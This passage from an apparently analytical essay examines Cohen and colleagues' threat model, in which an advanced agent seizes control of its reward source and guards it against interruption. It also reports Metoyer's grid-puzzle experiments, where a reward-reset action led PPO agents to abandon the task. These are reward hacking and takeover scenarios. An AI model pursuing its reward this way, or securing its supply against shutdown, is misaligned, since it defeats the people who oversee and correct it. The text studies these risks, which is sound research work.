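Critics have mostly disputed the idea that the agent would aim at reward at all. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward, so it may produce an agent that likes clean floors and has no interest in the number. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game working out what brings reward, and an agent that can do that already has theories about the source of its reward. But this argument covers only agents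 whose work keeps changing, and Cohen accepts that an agent could do some narrow jobs well without such a theory. Even when an agent has one, the theory doesn't by itself make it care about the camera more than the box.

The interviewers also objected that the agent could change its own code more easily than it could take over the world. Cohen answered that a hacked memory cell would hold its value only until someone shut the machine down, so the agent would need to control its surroundings as well. The interviewers also suggested that designers could block the camera during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen thinks the agent could learn that reward is what the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the "doesn't count" button. He was open to the idea that a long series of such corrections might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to take seriously.

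He also names exceptions. The test may not be worthwhile for an agent that optimizes only its next few rewards, and Cohen has deliberately designed an agent that violates the second assumption.

### Which assumptions a curious agent meets

Cohen and colleagues didn't write about curiosity, so the entries below apply their assumptions to a case they don't discuss.

| Assumption | Curious agent in the maze | Capable planner in a real building |
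|---|---|---|
| Theories about the source of reward | no, its predictor forecasts images and not rewards | yes |
| Rational planning under uncertainty | no | yes |
| No overwhelming bias towards the distal model | fails, if it has any model of its reward | probably met |
| Cheap test | yes | yes |
| A possible way to take control | no | depends on its tools |
| Can win against people | no | unknown |

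The third row follows Cohen's comparison with chess. For a program that has only seen a chessboard, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler theory than one involving a computer on planet Earth that simulates the game. An agent that has only seen a maze is in much the same position. But an agent that works in a building full of computers and cameras needs to understand them anyway, so the theory that its reward depends on a camera adds little complexity.

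A curious agent meets the fourth assumption more easily than the agent with the magic box does, because watching the television is itself the test. During ordinary exploration, "reward is for learning" and "reward is for failing to predict" explain the reward equally well, since a new room provides both learning and prediction errors. In front of static, the agent soon stops learning but keeps getting reward, which only the second theory explains. A curious planner can therefore find out just by looking around that its reward can continue without the learning it was meant to encourage. It doesn't need a sheet of paper or have to touch any part of the reward process.

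Once it had found this out, the agent would not need to seize its camera or predictor to benefit. The harm Cohen describes comes from the next step, in which the agent makes its supply of reward more secure, and that step is the same whether the reward comes from a screen of static or a sheet of paper. A curious planner that guards a television needs the television, the camera, its own program, a power supply and nobody to interrupt it. An agent that controls a number needs much the same things, except for the television.

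### A capped reward that still cost the task

If the trouble with a noisy TV is that the total reward never runs out, a cap on the total should help. Metoyer tested this with a reward modelled on hunger. His agent has three needs, for exploring, for grasping objects and for opening doors. Each starts at 0.5 and grows a little on every step. New views, picking things up and opening doors reduce them. The agent's overall drive is the sum of the squared needs,

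$$D = h_{\text{explore}}^2 + h_{\text{grasp}}^2 + h_{\text{open}}^2$$

which starts at $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. The reward on each step is the fall in $D$, and it is negative when the needs grow. Added up over an episode, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Drive can't be negative, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 in an episode. Metoyer proves that the cap holds with discounting too.

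The agent also has an action that resets all three needs to zero. Using it at the start earns the full 0.75. If each need then grows by 1/160 a step, after sixteen steps every need is at 0.1 and $D$ is at 0.03. The agent loses 0.03 over those steps, and a second reset only restores that 0.03. After the first use, the reset therefore gives the agent almost nothing, unlike a remote control that brings up new pictures.

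The tasks were two small grid puzzles. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. In KeyCorridor, it needs a key to get through a locked door and pick up a ball. The agent gets a reward of up to 1 for solving a puzzle, and less for slower solutions. Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time towards the end of training.

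Agents solved the DoorKey puzzle in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and in 71 of 80 without it, from the same random starting points. In KeyCorridor, they succeeded in none of 20 runs with the action and in all 20 without it. The reset action made the need-based reward harmful instead of helpful. In one DoorKey setting, agents with only the task reward solved the puzzle in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the need-based reward raised this to 20, and adding the reset action as well lowered it to 1.

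The agents did this although solving the puzzle would have earned more reward. Metoyer searched for the shortest solutions in 200 random layouts of each puzzle and calculated the total reward for each. In DoorKey, an agent that pressed once or twice and then solved the puzzle could get at least 1.46 in every layout he checked. The trained agents got about 0.7, which was nearly all of the capped reward and almost nothing from the task. In an exact calculation on a smaller grid, the best policy also reached the goal, after pressing the reset at the start and perhaps once more on the way.

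Charging for the reset restored the task. These are the results for the slower growth rate in DoorKey, with 20 runs per row:

| Price per press | Runs that solved the puzzle | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |
| no reset action | 20 | – |

With a penalty of 0.1, the agents learned more slowly than they did without the reset, but every run eventually succeeded. Metoyer had predicted that most agents would keep pressing and fail. He registered 23 hypotheses before training, and 9 were wrong.

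The agents' behaviour doesn't look much like a rat pressing a lever to stimulate its own brain, though the paper calls it wireheading. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press the reset on 14% of steps, and when the needs grew at the slower rate, the trained agents pressed it less often. Their choices stayed nearly random, and of the 77 runs that reached the goal at some point and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task first. Metoyer also gives a more careful summary, in which the agents fail to learn the task, their behaviour stays diffuse, and the rate of pressing adjusts to how fast the needs grow.

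His explanation is that a random agent presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which is enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the cap. The steady small rewards then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. He did not test this. He worked out the cap and the value of solving only after the experiments had finished. The timing doesn't weaken the cap, which is a matter of arithmetic, but the comparison with solving is less secure because it assumes an agent that sees the whole grid, and these agents saw only seven squares by seven. The experiments cover two small puzzles and one learning method with nearly fixed settings. The bonus for acting unpredictably was also fixed, which could matter a lot for agents this close to random.

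Metoyer compares his reset with the television in the maze, since the agent controls both and neither helps with the task. But the prediction-error reward has no cap, and he says the television experiment lacks three things: a proven limit on the reward from the exploit, a demonstration that the best policy still solves the task, and a penalty that restores task performance. In the maze, staying with the television may have been the better policy for the reward the agents received. In his puzzles, a cap on total reward meant that abandoning the task was never the better policy, yet nearly all the agents failed the task, so the failure lies with the learner.

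A penalty would be harder to set for a television with a remote. A penalty of 0.1 is enough to discourage the reset, which is worth very little after the first press, but the remote gives 4 bits every time the agent presses it. If the agent could instead explore the endless row of new rooms, worth about 160 bits at a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty would have to exceed 2.4 bits a press. In a building the agent has already learned, it would have to be at least 4 bits, the full reward. A penalty on the button would not help with a television that changes channels by itself.
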